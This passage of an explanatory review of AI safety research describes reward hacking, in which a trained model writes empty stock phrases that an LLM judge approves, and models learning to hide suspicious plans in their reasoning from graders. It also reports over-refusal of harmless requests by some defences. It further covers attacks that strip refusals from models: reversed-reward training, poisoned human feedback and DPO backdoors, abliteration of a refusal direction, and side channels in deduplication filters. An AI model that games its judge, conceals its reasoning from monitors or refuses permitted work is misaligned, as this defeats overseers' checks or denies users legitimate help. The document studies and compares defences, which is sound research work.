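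| Model | Harmful requests answered | Instruction-following score | School maths score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 13% → 93% | 69 → 56 | 79 → 83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26% → 98% | 75 → 74 | 84 → 81 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 37% → 76% | 79 → 75 | 87 → 88 |
| Qwen3 14B | 47% → 97% | 81 → 71 | 92 → 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Llama-8B | 70% → 97% | 59 → 25 | 79 → 74 |

The compliance figures probably overstate how much harmful help the models gave. On StrongREJECT, a benchmark that scores compliance by degree, GPT-OSS-20B averaged only 46 out of 100. All of these safety scores also come from automated judges, which make errors.

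Russinovich and colleagues suggest that one prompt can have such a broad effect on a text model because removing refusal works like a switch, exposing abilities the model already had from pretraining. In an image generator, the same method raised the rate of harmful pictures from 56% to nearly 90% in the category it trained on, but had a weaker and less consistent effect on other categories. The team suspects that the image model had never fully learned some of the harmful concepts.

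The training also made a model rate 93% of a set of harmful prompts as less harmful than before, and its average rating fell from 8.0 to 6.0 on a scale of 0 to 9. An operator who uses one model both to answer requests and to check them could therefore lose both safeguards at once.

This attack adds no exposure in the sense defined earlier, since it only returns a model to an unprotected state. GRPO is a general training method, used for mathematics as well as safety training, so attackers would have it even if nobody trained models to refuse. An attacker who holds the weights can also edit them directly. The finding matters more to people who adapt models for honest purposes, because it shows how little training it takes to undo refusal. Microsoft says that safety training still meaningfully reduces harmful outputs in many real deployments. It advises teams to run safety evaluations alongside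 capability tests whenever they adapt a model. Such evaluations would very likely reveal a jump from 13% to 93%.

### Corrupted human feedback

An attacker without access to the weights or the judge might still influence the people who rate answers. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) considers a dishonest annotator whose choices help train the reward model. The annotator writes harmful requests that contain a secret trigger and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The aim is a backdoor that makes the model comply with any harmful request containing the trigger.

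Rando and Tramèr simulated this by altering a public set of about 42,500 comparisons. Corrupting 212 of them, or 0.5%, was enough to mislead the reward model. When the trigger was present, the model scored the safer answer higher in 44% of pairs, down from 75% and slightly worse than chance. Its accuracy on pairs without the trigger held up even with 10% of the data corrupted, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem.

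Getting the backdoor into the finished model was much harder. For models with up to 13 billion parameters, the attacker had to corrupt around 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100. During reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and the attacker can neither choose nor label them, so the corrupted reward model can only reinforce harmful answers that the model produces itself. The 5% figure also assumes that the developer reuses the annotators' requests during reinforcement learning. A smaller share was enough when training ran longer or when the attacker targeted a single harmful topic.

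If all annotators do equal amounts of work, 5% means one dishonest annotator in a team of 20, or 50 in a team of 1,000. Rando and Tramèr mention a simple precaution, having one person write the request and another rank the answers. If 5% of annotators were working together and the developer assigned rankers at random, only 5% of their requests would reach an accomplice, leaving 0.25% of all comparisons corrupted. Honest rankers would mark the safer answer as better for the other 95% of those requests, which would teach the model to ignore the trigger.

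Many developers have since adopted direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the main model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found that poisoning DPO had only limited success, even though DPO removes the stage that blocked most of the corruption in 2023. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, two models learned to favour the attacker's answer in about 99% of the poisoned pairs, but on new prompts they produced the behaviour the attacker wanted only 30% and 7% of the time. The paper suggests this may be because DPO teaches a model which of two answers is preferable, but does not directly make the preferred answer likely. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) similarly notes that corrupted preferences affect the trained model less directly and less predictably than corrupted numerical rewards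 do.

An attacker might also poison more than one stage of training. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) planted a backdoor during ordinary fine-tuning and then applied DPO, on models with up to 8 billion parameters. DPO with clean comparisons disabled the backdoor, so the model's answers scored about the same with and without the trigger. Clean comparisons can therefore repair some earlier damage, though a backdoor that can no longer be triggered in tests may still be partly present in the weights.

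These experiments all used small models, but they all indicate that human feedback is harder to poison than a safety classifier's training data, where 32 mislabelled examples could be enough. It is unclear whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the feedback or, as with those classifiers, a roughly fixed number of examples.

### Judges that approve empty answers

Reward hacking occurs when a model learns to earn high scores without doing what its developers wanted. It can happen without an attacker, because training reinforces answers that score well.

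*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from a training run that collapsed. A model was being trained to solve problems, and a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged each answer by comparing it with the correct one. The trained model's replies shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had stopped solving the problems and was writing only stock phrases of the kind that introduce a solution, which the judge kept approving.

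The team then gave a range of judges ten replies with no content, such as a punctuation mark or an opening phrase. On a set of factual and common-sense questions, the judges wrongly approved them at these rates:

| Judge | Average over the ten replies | Most successful reply |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 66.2% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 51.4% | 70.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.0% | 15.7% |
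| OpenAI o1 | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| Zhao and colleagues' retrained 7B judge | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The paper describes the weakness as widespread and includes o1 and Claude 4 among the affected models, but both made far fewer errors on these questions than the open-weight judges. All the models in the table are now old. Even a low error rate can matter in training, because when a judge mistakenly approves one answer in a group of bad ones, that answer gets a large advantage.

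Zhao and colleagues found that larger judges were often more vulnerable. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) suggests that this kind of failure occurs because judges tend to solve the question themselves instead of assessing the given answer, and that larger models do so more. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues substantially reduced the errors by removing the question from the judge's prompt, so that the judge saw only the two answers to compare. Asking the judge to reason step by step, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help.

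Their main remedy was to retrain the judges on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 model-written solutions, each cut to its first sentence and labelled as wrong. The retrained judges approved almost none of the ten empty replies, and the smaller one still agreed closely with human graders on normal answers.

In March 2026, Unit 42's *Auditing the Gatekeepers* made a stronger claim. It reported a 99% success rate in bypassing controls with a tool that automatically finds harmless-looking text that changes a judge's verdict, and said that retraining on such text could bring that rate near zero. Unit 42 is the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor that promotes its own products in the report.

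*AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), the research paper on the same tool, supports a narrower conclusion. The team tested whether judges could recognise wrong answers, mostly in mathematics, and say they did not try to get harmful content past a safety filter. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, but only when the inserted text replaced the whole answer. The team counted a success if any text in a collection worked, and one collection had 936 texts. The median success rate for a single text was about 30%. When the team added the texts to a complete but wrong answer, which is closer to real use, the average success rate was 58% on the weakest judge, 28% on another and at most 23% on the rest.

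Retraining brought the rate near zero on familiar texts, but results on unfamiliar ones depended on the judge. Qwen3-30B's rate fell from 98% to under 1%. Simple retraining left the rate for Omni-Judge, which specialises in mathematics, at 32%, slightly higher than before. Balancing the training examples across nine kinds of text reduced Omni-Judge's rate to 10%. Zhao and colleagues' retrained judge had resisted the original ten replies, but it approved between 2% and 10% of wrong answers when Li and colleagues tried their larger collection.

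Li and colleagues also studied training in which nobody supplied hostile text. They used GRPO to train a very small model on 500 mathematics problems in ten separate runs, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. In five of the ten runs, the judge approved at least 200 wrong answers. Across these runs and a similar set on easier problems, 88% of the wrongly approved answers were empty. With the retrained judge, no run had more than 200 wrong approvals, and the average in the first set of runs fell from 655 to 42.

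A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, exploited the original judge less, but the judge still gave between 96 and 191 wrong approvals in each of three runs. Another judge, General-Verifier, had resisted almost all of the prepared texts, with error rates below 4%, but all five training runs that used it collapsed. It had begun to generate final answers for solutions that broke off early, and then approved them. A fixed set of test inputs can therefore miss errors that a model will find over thousands of attempts.

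There is less evidence about judges that score harmfulness. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared several with human labels on 596 replies. A purpose-built classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful replies, but about one in six of the replies it marked as harmful was harmless according to the human majority. Three general chat models erred in the opposite direction, marking harmful replies as harmless. If used to assign rewards, the classifier would sometimes punish good answers and push the model towards refusing too much, while the chat models would reward harmful answers more often.

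### Filters on fine-tuning services

Some providers fine-tune their closed-weight models on data that customers upload. A law firm might submit thousands of its contracts with summaries and receive a private version of the model that writes in the firm's style. The customer never holds the weights but can still change them, including the parts responsible for refusal.

Filters on ordinary conversations don't cover training examples, which are not requests and which the model doesn't answer, so the provider has to check uploaded data separately. If customers can also choose how the service scores answers, the provider has to check the scoring too. The Microsoft experiment needed only one mild prompt. Almost all of the danger was in the judge's instructions, so a filter that examined only the data would have found little to flag.

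*Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs* (2025) shows that filtering each text separately is not enough to stop a determined customer.

Text filters also work poorly when the data comes from many contributors. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed 100 poisoned examples, designed to make a model leak private training data, with 5,040 harmless ones. It tested three detectors of unusual text and a language model that judged quality. The best of the four missed more than half of the poisoned examples, which looked like ordinary training material on the right subject.

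A provider can also examine the model's activations as it processes the data. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) trains a probe on the activations at the last token of each text to estimate the probability that the text is harmful. The provider rejects texts that score above an upper threshold and sends those between that and a lower threshold for review. The approach relies on the model representing harmful meaning internally even when the words look innocent. Fine-tuning could change those representations and make the probe less accurate, but the paper cites earlier work in which some representations persisted after fine-tuning.

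*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends activation monitors because they depend on the model's internal representation of the text, which can make them harder to bypass than text-only filters. It also says that they need calibration and validation. Anthropic's tests of a probe on conversations add little support, because they found too few vulnerabilities to show that the probe made the system more robust, and they did not involve fine-tuning data. Activation monitors are promising for fine-tuning services, but the case for them still rests more on reasoning than on measurement.

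Probes may be most useful when the provider counts flags across a whole dataset. Suppose a customer submits 10,000 examples and the probe wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless text. A clean dataset would produce about 50 flags, usually within 14 of that number in either direction. If 32 of the examples were harmful and the probe caught 90% of them, the total would rise to about 79, which would be suspicious even though no single flag would prove anything. The provider would need a separate baseline for each subject, since a hospital's data would produce more false flags than a bookshop's.

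If the filters miss something, the provider can still test the fine-tuned model before the customer uses it. Testing should show whether the model has generally stopped refusing harmful requests, but it is unlikely to reveal a backdoor whose trigger the testers don't know. The provider can also keep running its classifiers on the fine-tuned model's inputs and outputs.

### Monitors as training signals

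A provider with a good probe might be tempted to use it in training by lowering the reward for any answer that triggers it. The model could then earn a higher reward either by behaving better or by changing its activations so that the probe no longer reacts, and training would reinforce either change. Once a monitor's output affects the reward, the model learns to satisfy the monitor, just as Zhao and colleagues' model learned to satisfy its judge, and the absence of an alert is no longer good evidence of safe behaviour.

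Developers can avoid this by keeping some monitors out of training and using them only to evaluate the result. A developer who discards every version that sets off such a monitor still selects for versions that don't. But this selection is far weaker when choosing the best of ten finished models than over thousands of training updates that each reward the model for not setting off the monitor.

The same problem affects chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write before they answer. Developers read it for signs of deception or other misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about a model's behaviour. If a grader penalises suspicious plans in the reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still carrying them out.

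OpenAI normally hides the reasoning from the graders that set rewards, but it has disclosed that graders read the reasoning in some of the training of recent models. OpenAI argued that this had not damaged monitorability. A reviewer at Redwood Research, an outside safety organisation, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI's own evaluation had also found that reinforcement learning at current scales does not appear to make reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor. These findings suggest that brief or accidental exposure does limited damage, but they do not suggest that a company could safely grade the reasoning on purpose.

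## Refusal concentrated in a small part of the weights

Training with reversed rewards can undo a model's refusals, but so can a method that needs no training. In many models, refusal depends on a small part of the internal activity, and someone who holds the weights can find that part and remove it.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues argued that refusal depends on a single direction in a model's activations, and they removed that direction from 13 models with up to 72 billion parameters, according to *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (Hadetskyi, Pasquini and Sorokin, 2026). People now call this kind of edit abliteration. Like other ways of removing refusal, it adds no exposure, but it shows that refusal training leaves a weak point, which several research groups have tried to strengthen.

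### What removing a direction does

An activation is a list of numbers, so one can picture it as a point in space. To find the refusal direction, researchers record a model's activations on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, average each set, and subtract:

refusal direction = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, averaging (3, 4) for harmful requests and (0, 4) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 0), which lies along the first axis. Removing that direction sets the first number to zero, so (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). The rest of the model then receives the same activation for both kinds of request, so it answers the harmful one too.

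Real activations contain thousands of numbers, and the edit removes only the part that lies along one direction, so an edited model keeps nearly all of its knowledge. Across the 24 models that Hadetskyi and colleagues edited, the largest drop in MMLU score was 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Treating refusal as a single direction is a simplification. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, cite work that found several independent refusal directions, and other work that found different directions for different kinds of refusal. In the latter work, steering a model along any of the directions had nearly the same effect on how much it refused. Refusal may therefore occupy several dimensions and still be concentrated enough to remove.

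### Why refusal training concentrates refusal

Refusals in training data tend to start with the same few words, such as "I'm sorry". Labunets (2026) argues in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* that this repetition is one cause of the concentration.

During training, each example corrects the model's activations so that the right next token becomes more likely. For the first token of a refusal, the correction to the final activation points along:

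correction = *w* − *m*

Here *w* is the model's internal vector for the token the refusal should start with, and *m* is the average of the vectors for all tokens, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them. If every refusal starts with the same token, *w* is the same in every example, so the corrections point in roughly the same direction whether the request was about weapons or fraud.

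Labunets measures how concentrated a set of vectors is by its stable rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry most of its strength. For the first tokens themselves, it has a simple form:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that start with the most common token)

The stable rank is 1 if all refusals start with the same token, and 10 if they start with ten different tokens equally often. Adding a few unusual refusals barely raises it. For example, if 90% still start with the same token, the stable rank is about 1.1.

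The experiments used only one very small model, a version of OLMo 2 with one billion parameters. When Labunets fine-tuned it on refusals with more varied openings, the corrections and the resulting activations spread over more directions, and removing a single direction did less to suppress refusal. Training and the finished model matched only partly, so repeated openings are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Varying the openings takes a developer almost no effort, so it is worth trying on larger models.

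Hadetskyi and colleagues mention related work in which a model learned to give long refusals that spread the safety signal over many tokens. Removing the refusal direction then had much less effect, as one would expect if the weakness comes from refusal depending on the first few words.

### Safety neurons

Some researchers look for the individual neurons that produce a refusal. Neurons are small units in a model that respond to particular patterns in the input. The Palo Alto Networks team behind *AdvJudge-Zero* ranked neurons by how much each one's activation changed when a harmful request became harder for the model to recognise, and by how strongly the neuron pushed the reply towards refusing words. *Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) reports that 50 of the 350,208 neurons examined in Qwen3-4B, or 0.014%, controlled the form of the model's refusals.

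Disabling those 50 neurons changed the form of the reply on 80% of 520 harmful prompts. In 296 cases, the model replaced its stock refusal with a warning that the request was illegal or unethical. In another 96, the reply became hedged and hard to classify. Only three replies complied, and all three included disclaimers. The warnings continued even after the team disabled 500 neurons.

A smaller test in the same paper seems to conflict with the larger one. When the team disabled the top 50 neurons, they counted 12 of 14 prompts as changing from refusal to compliance. They checked only the first 60 tokens of each reply, so they may have counted some warnings as compliance. The larger test is a better measure of harm because it separated warnings from compliance.

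Unit 42's *Introducing a New Angle on LLM Safety* presents the study to a wider audience. It gives the 80% figure but leaves out the three harmful replies, and concludes that refusal is a thin layer that an attacker could disable. The original paper describes a thin layer of stock phrases over much sturdier safety behaviour. Unit 42 also recommends its parent company's filters. External filters are a sensible addition, but the experiment doesn't show that a model becomes dangerous without these 50 neurons.

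Other work has found more serious effects. *SafeNeuron* (2026) reports that switching off neurons associated with refusal sharply reduced safe responses. Liu and colleagues cite a study of Llama 2 in which disabling one component, with 0.006% of the parameters, raised the success rate of attacks from 4% to 64%. The reassuring figure from the Qwen3-4B study may therefore not apply to other models or methods, though these results don't contradict it, since the methods select different parts of different models.

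Models also differ in how much their refusals depend on a few neurons. Liu and colleagues measured how strongly models favoured refusing words over complying ones before and after disabling each model's top 50 neurons. The preference fell by 61% in Qwen3-4B and by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-3-4B, but did not change in Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B is still vulnerable to removal of its refusal direction, which made it answer about two-thirds of harmful requests in a separate study.

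Disabling neurons sometimes made replies safer. Of the model's replies to 17 prompts about suicide, seven changed from unclear to a definite refusal. The team suggests that some of the 50 neurons had been softening the wording, while other neurons, specific to suicide, kept working.

### Models that resist removal

Hadetskyi and colleagues applied the same partial edit to 24 open-weight models, ranging from 600 million to one trillion parameters. Refusal hardly changed in some of them, including Mistral-Large and GLM 4.7. A model's safety training method and architecture helped predict whether it would resist the edit, but its size did not.

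Refusal was harder to remove from some models because it was spread more widely through them than earlier work had suggested, especially in large mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each token. If one sub-network no longer produces a refusal, others can partly make up for it.

A model that resists this edit may not resist other edits. The researchers work for Cracken AI, a company that wants models without refusals for authorised security testing, and they designed their data around cybersecurity. They also used the same procedure on every model to allow comparison, whereas an attacker would adapt it to the target.

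The study counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". This method may count a reply that opens with a caution and then helps as a refusal, and an evasive reply without a stock phrase as compliance. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues, 2025) found that this kind of search tended to overestimate refusals, so some of the resistant models may be less resistant than they appear.

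### Training refusal to survive

Several defences disturb a model's activations during training so that it learns to refuse even when part of the usual signal is missing. ReFAT removes the refusal direction, and latent adversarial training (LAT) makes other harmful changes to the activations. Circuit Breakers and RepBend instead change how the model represents harmful content.

In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) compared these defences with their own method, DDO, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Their attackers had the weights but did not retrain the model. The simplest attacker removed one direction. Another used software that searches for the most effective edit. The third measured the direction again after each removal and removed what was left, up to eight times. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the altered model answered, then the share of harmless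 but alarming-sounding requests that the defended model answered before any attack.

| Defence | One direction removed | Automated search | Repeated removal, worst case | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 89% | not given | 95% |
| LAT | 7% | 82% | not given | 21% |
| ReFAT | 4% | 85% | 60% | 60% |
| Circuit Breakers | 1% | 24% | 75% | 96% |
| RepBend | 5% | 1% | 58% | 98% |
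| DDO | 2% | 18% | 65% | 92% |

Every defence in the table works well against the simplest attack, so that attack alone is a weak test of a defence. LAT and ReFAT make the model refuse many harmless requests, and neither stops the automated search. RepBend has the best overall results on this model, but an attacker who keeps measuring the direction still gets answers to more than half of the harmful requests.

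A defence's results depend heavily on the model. Muhamed and colleagues found that RepBend cut the success rate of the simple attack to zero on Yi-1.5-9B but only from 86% to 81% on Mistral-7B. A developer therefore can't rely on results from a different model.

### Decoy directions

DDO interferes with the attacker's measurement and leaves the refusal mechanism unchanged. The developer rewires a few little-used neurons so that harmful requests cause a large extra change in the activations, in a direction unrelated to refusal. When the attacker subtracts the two averages, this decoy makes up most of the difference.

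Adding a third number to the earlier example shows the effect. Harmless requests still average (0, 4, 0), but the decoy moves the average for harmful ones to (3, 4, 30). The attacker now finds the direction (3, 0, 30), which is less than six degrees from the decoy's axis. If a later step in the model adds a new refusal signal of (3, 0, 0), removing the attacker's direction from that signal leaves about (2.97, 0, −0.30), so almost all of it remains.

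Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how much the attacker's directions can overlap with those that carry refusal:

overlap ≤ (strength of refusal in the measured differences) / (strength of the weakest direction the attacker removes)

In the example, the limit is 3 divided by about 30.1, or 0.1, where 0 means no overlap and 1 means a shared direction.

DDO reduced the simple attack's success rate to below 10% on models from six families, including Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Mistral. One optimisation run takes about two minutes on a single processor, compared with one to 15 hours for the trained defences. DDO lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU score from 68.1 to 66.8 and its conversation quality score from 7.9 to 7.4 out of 10.

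A decoy is less useful against an attacker who expects it, because the attacker can remove it, measure again and eventually reach the real signal. This is how the attack's success rate rose to 65%. Using several decoys helps, but each must be weaker, because the squares of their strengths can only add up to a fixed total. If one decoy can have a strength of 30, four equal ones can each have only 15. In a test, moving from one group of decoys to four raised the success rate of an attack on one direction from 10% to 27%, but lowered that of an attack on 16 directions from 5% to 2%.

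The defence also assumes that the attacker has never had access to the original model. A company that has already published an unprotected version gains little by releasing a protected one, since anyone can use the earlier version instead.

### Making harmful and harmless requests harder to separate

Attackers can estimate a refusal direction because harmful and harmless requests produce clearly different activations. INSEP trains the model to reduce this difference. Its measure of separability compares the gap between the two groups with the variation inside them:

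separability = (difference between the means)² / (variance of the harmful group + variance of the harmless group)

All three quantities are measured along the estimated refusal direction. With means of 3 and 0 and variances of 1, the separability is 4.5. If training narrows the difference between the means to 1, the separability falls to 0.5. Shrinking all the activations equally would not lower it, because the top and bottom of the fraction would shrink by the same factor.

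If the two groups became identical in every respect, the model could no longer distinguish the requests it should refuse. The training therefore also rewards the model for reproducing its original refusals and answers to harmless requests. Refusal then has to depend on features that remain after the estimated direction is removed.

Brugere and colleagues at J.P. Morgan tested INSEP and six other defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of their five attacks edited the weights, and the fifth put a cooperative opening into the model's reply. On Qwen2.5-7B, removing one direction gave an average harm score of 0.80 without a defence and 0.05 with INSEP, on a scale from 0 to 1. The automated search was the most effective attack against INSEP, scoring 0.17. With INSEP, the model's MMLU score did not fall, and the model answered 93.6% of harmless requests, down from 94.9%.

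The team judged the defences on more than harm because a broken model can look safe. On one model, LAT brought the harm score down to 0.003 but refused 86% of harmless requests. Their overall score was:

score = (1 − harm) × (lowest of coherence, directness and willingness to answer harmless requests) × (share of MMLU score kept)

The score is a product of several parts, so a defence has to do well on all of them. INSEP scored highest on all eight models when harm was averaged across attacks. Its mean score was 0.80, compared with 0.56 for the next-best defence and 0.47 with no defence.

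Some of INSEP's lead comes from the settings. The team ran the other defences with their published defaults. When it searched for better settings on Qwen2.5-7B, the best rival's score rose from 0.46 to 0.76, compared with 0.86 for INSEP with its defaults. DDO appeared too late for the comparison, so no direct test compares it with INSEP.

The attackers in INSEP's tests partly adapted to the defence by measuring the direction on the defended model and choosing the settings that worked best. The defence also held when they used requests that were not used in its training. The tests did not include an attacker who optimises a new direction specifically against the defended model. Decoys lost most of their effect under repeated measurement, and INSEP has not been tested against an equally persistent attack.

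### Safety from pretraining

Other developers build safety into pretraining, before the model learns to refuse. They can filter out harmful text, rewrite some of it as educational or cautionary material, and tag text as harmful or safe. If they combine these methods, the model's safety should depend less on a single direction.

Agnihotri and colleagues tested this on versions of SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, that differed only in the safety measures used during pretraining. They gave each version 50 harmful and 50 harmless requests before and after removing one direction. The version that combined filtering, rewriting, tags and example refusals changed least. A version with only filtering and rewriting initially refused harmful requests most often but lost many of those refusals after the edit.

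The attack in this study may have been weak. It left the refusals of an undefended Qwen3 model intact, whereas Muhamed and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Qwen3-8B and got answers to 91% of harmful requests. The attacker also did not adapt to the defence, and the study measured refusals but not general ability. Combining several measures looks sensible, but the results don't show how much protection this would give against a competent attacker.

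Pretraining measures also can't protect an existing model unless its developer repeats pretraining, the most expensive part of training.

### False answers after removal

All of these defences try to keep refusal in place. In *Fool's Gold*, Russinovich (2026) instead assumes that the attacker will remove it, and trains the model to give convincing but wrong answers once refusal is gone. Russinovich compares the method to the decoy documents that security teams leave for intruders.

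The training simulates the attack by switching off the model's refusals. In this state, the model learns to answer dangerous requests with an error in one critical element, such as a quantity or the order of steps. Separate training goals preserve its normal refusals and harmless answers when the attack isn't being simulated.

A model can learn to behave differently once its refusal has been removed. Russinovich trained Qwen3-14B to write a harmless marker phrase in response to certain prompts. When the training took place under a simulated removal attack, the phrase appeared in 0.55% of replies from the intact model and 99.98% of replies after a real removal. With ordinary training, it appeared in 78% of replies before removal and 0.14% afterwards.

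The main tests, on chemical and biological hazards, covered eight models from five families, the largest with 122 billion parameters. Seven of the eight met targets that Russinovich had set in advance for both effectiveness and normal usefulness. After refusal was removed, 51% to 90% of these models' answers contained an error that a judge model classified as fatal to the procedure. Undefended models also make such errors, but the defence raised the rate by 27 to 84 percentage points.

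An attacker can make the same request several times. If 70% of answers are wrong and the answers are independent, the chance that at least one of five is right is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, though the attacker still has to work out which one. Russinovich tested an attacker who compares 64 answers to the same request and keeps what most of them agree on. This produced a fully usable procedure for 8.3% of requests on Qwen3-14B, and for considerably more on some other models. If the attacker could also check whether each element was correct, the figure for Qwen3-14B rose to 41.7%.

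The defence doesn't protect against someone who already has reliable information and retrains the model on it. Like DDO, it also fails if the original model is public. Unlike the other defences, it could cause unintended harm by giving wrong answers about hazardous substances. For example, someone might use an edited copy to check a safety procedure without knowing that it gives false answers. Russinovich acknowledges that safe deployment would need closer supervision of the false content than the study provides.

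### If anyone can retrain the model

The obvious objection to all this work is that an attacker with the weights can retrain them. Microsoft's experiment with reversed rewards needed only one mild prompt for the retraining. Russinovich also cites research in which fine-tuning defeated the whole class of tamper-resistance defences. Muhamed and colleagues exclude retraining from their threat model, and Brugere and colleagues treat it as a separate problem.

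Muhamed and colleagues reply that most people who remove a model's refusals use public software that edits the weights in minutes, without any retraining. Thousands of models with their refusals removed are already available online. A defence against editing would stop people who lack the skill or patience for training.

That reply is weaker than it sounds, because one person can retrain the model and share it with everyone else. Suppose 1,000 people would use a free editing tool on a new model, but only ten would retrain it. The defence reduces the number of people with a stripped model by 99% if nobody shares the result, but all 1,000 can have one if any of the ten posts a copy online. For a popular open-weight model, the defence would probably cause a short delay and little else, since Russinovich says edited copies appear within days.

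It could achieve more if attackers are unlikely to share, for example when a company gives the weights to a few business customers. False answers may also outlast refusal, since retraining a model to comply doesn't teach it which facts are correct. Russinovich tested some retraining of this kind and found that the effect persisted to varying degrees across models and attacks.

The refusal direction might also matter for closed models. Attackers can't edit these models' weights, but some automated jailbreaks may suppress the refusal direction through the wording of a prompt. DDO reduced the success rate of one automated jailbreak on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 28% to 2%, which supports this idea. But the same jailbreak still succeeded 31% of the time with ReFAT, which also protects the refusal direction, so the connection is uncertain.

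### Side effects of steering

Refusal can also weaken without an attack. Developers sometimes steer a model by adding a chosen direction to its activations while it runs, for instance to change its tone or language. This is quicker than retraining and easy to reverse, but the added direction also reaches the parts of the model that control refusal.

Liu and colleagues saw this when they steered Qwen3-4B to answer English prompts in Chinese, which worked on 99.1% of 580 prompts. At strengths up to 30, the steering increased the model's preference for refusal words. At 50, that preference fell by about half. Since the language change reached its full effect only above about 40, a developer who raised the strength to make the change reliable could weaken refusal without noticing.

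The measurement covers only the model's preference for its first word, so it doesn't show that the model went on to give harmful answers. It also comes from a single kind of steering. The change of sign still matters in practice, because the steering would have looked beneficial in a safety test at low strength.

Permanent edits can have side effects too. Muhamed and colleagues added an edit to DDO to stop the model from refusing harmless requests. The share of these requests it answered rose from 92% to 99%, and the simple attack became slightly less successful, but the automated search's success rate rose from 18% to 22%. In Qwen3.5-2B, Liu and colleagues disabled 20 neurons to stop the model from giving in when users insisted on something false. The model stopped giving in across long conversations, but it became worse at correcting a false statement the first time it appeared.

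A developer who steers or edits a model should repeat the safety tests with the exact version and strength that users will get. Testing at higher strengths would also show how close the chosen setting is to the point where refusal starts to weaken.

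## What a safeguard reveals to an attacker

Finding a refusal direction requires a model's weights, but anyone with an account can observe a safeguard's decisions. Each decision depends on the data the safeguard uses, so if any of that data is secret, the decision reveals something about it. For example, a filter that stops a model from repeating its training data has to compare each reply with that data, so a blocked reply suggests that its text was in the training data.

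A single decision reveals little. If the safeguard blocks a request with probability *q*, the average information in the outcome, measured in bits, is at most:

information per decision = −*q* log₂ *q* − (1 − *q*) log₂ (1 − *q*)

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A classifier that flags 0.05% of traffic, as Anthropic's did, reveals about 0.006 bits per ordinary request, because anyone could guess that the request would get through. If an attacker instead picks requests that the classifier is as likely to block as to allow, each outcome reveals up to one bit, about 160 times as much. The attacker can send thousands of such requests.

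### Filters that remove duplicates

Developers usually remove repeated items from training data, partly for privacy, because a model is more likely to memorise an item that appears many times. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that this filtering can expose what the data contained.

*When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who wants to know whether a certain image was in the training set of an image classifier. To show why this knowledge can be sensitive, the paper gives the example of a model trained on the records of patients with a particular disease. Knowing that someone's record was included reveals that they have the disease.

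Some filters delete every copy of a repeated item from the training data. An attacker can use such a filter to find out whether a particular image was in the data by adding a copy of it with a wrong label. If the original was there, the filter deletes both, and the model never learns the wrong label. If the original was absent, the attacker's copy survives and the model learns from it. The attacker can then tell which happened by asking the model to classify the image.

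Debenedetti and colleagues tested this attack with 250 target images from CIFAR-10, a public collection of small pictures. It identified 98.0% of the targets that had been in the training set, at a false positive rate of 0.01%. A standard attack, which examines only the model's confidence, identified 2.7%.

Part of that difference comes from planting the copy. An older attack, which also plants a mislabelled copy, identified 4.0% of the targets when the developer left duplicates in and 79.3% when the filter removed them. Only the filter changed, so this comparison is better evidence that filtering increases exposure. Filters that keep one copy of each repeated image leak less, with the new attack identifying 40.9% of the targets, because the attacker's copy sometimes survives even when the original was present.

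The filter can also undermine differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that one record has only a limited effect on the finished model. Developers obtain it by adding random noise during training. The parameter ε sets the limit. Leaving aside a tiny allowance for exceptions:

probability of any outcome with the record ≤ e^ε × probability of that outcome without it

Under differential privacy with an ε of 1, adding one record can make an outcome at most 2.7 times as likely. This limit assumes that adding the record changes nothing else in the training set. Debenedetti and colleagues broke that assumption by planting 256 near-copies of a single image, so that the presence of that image determined whether a filter for near-duplicates removed the copies. In a system with a nominal ε of 1, the true value was at least 7.5, which allows a factor of about 1,800. The noise worked as intended,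 but the guarantee covered only the data left after filtering.

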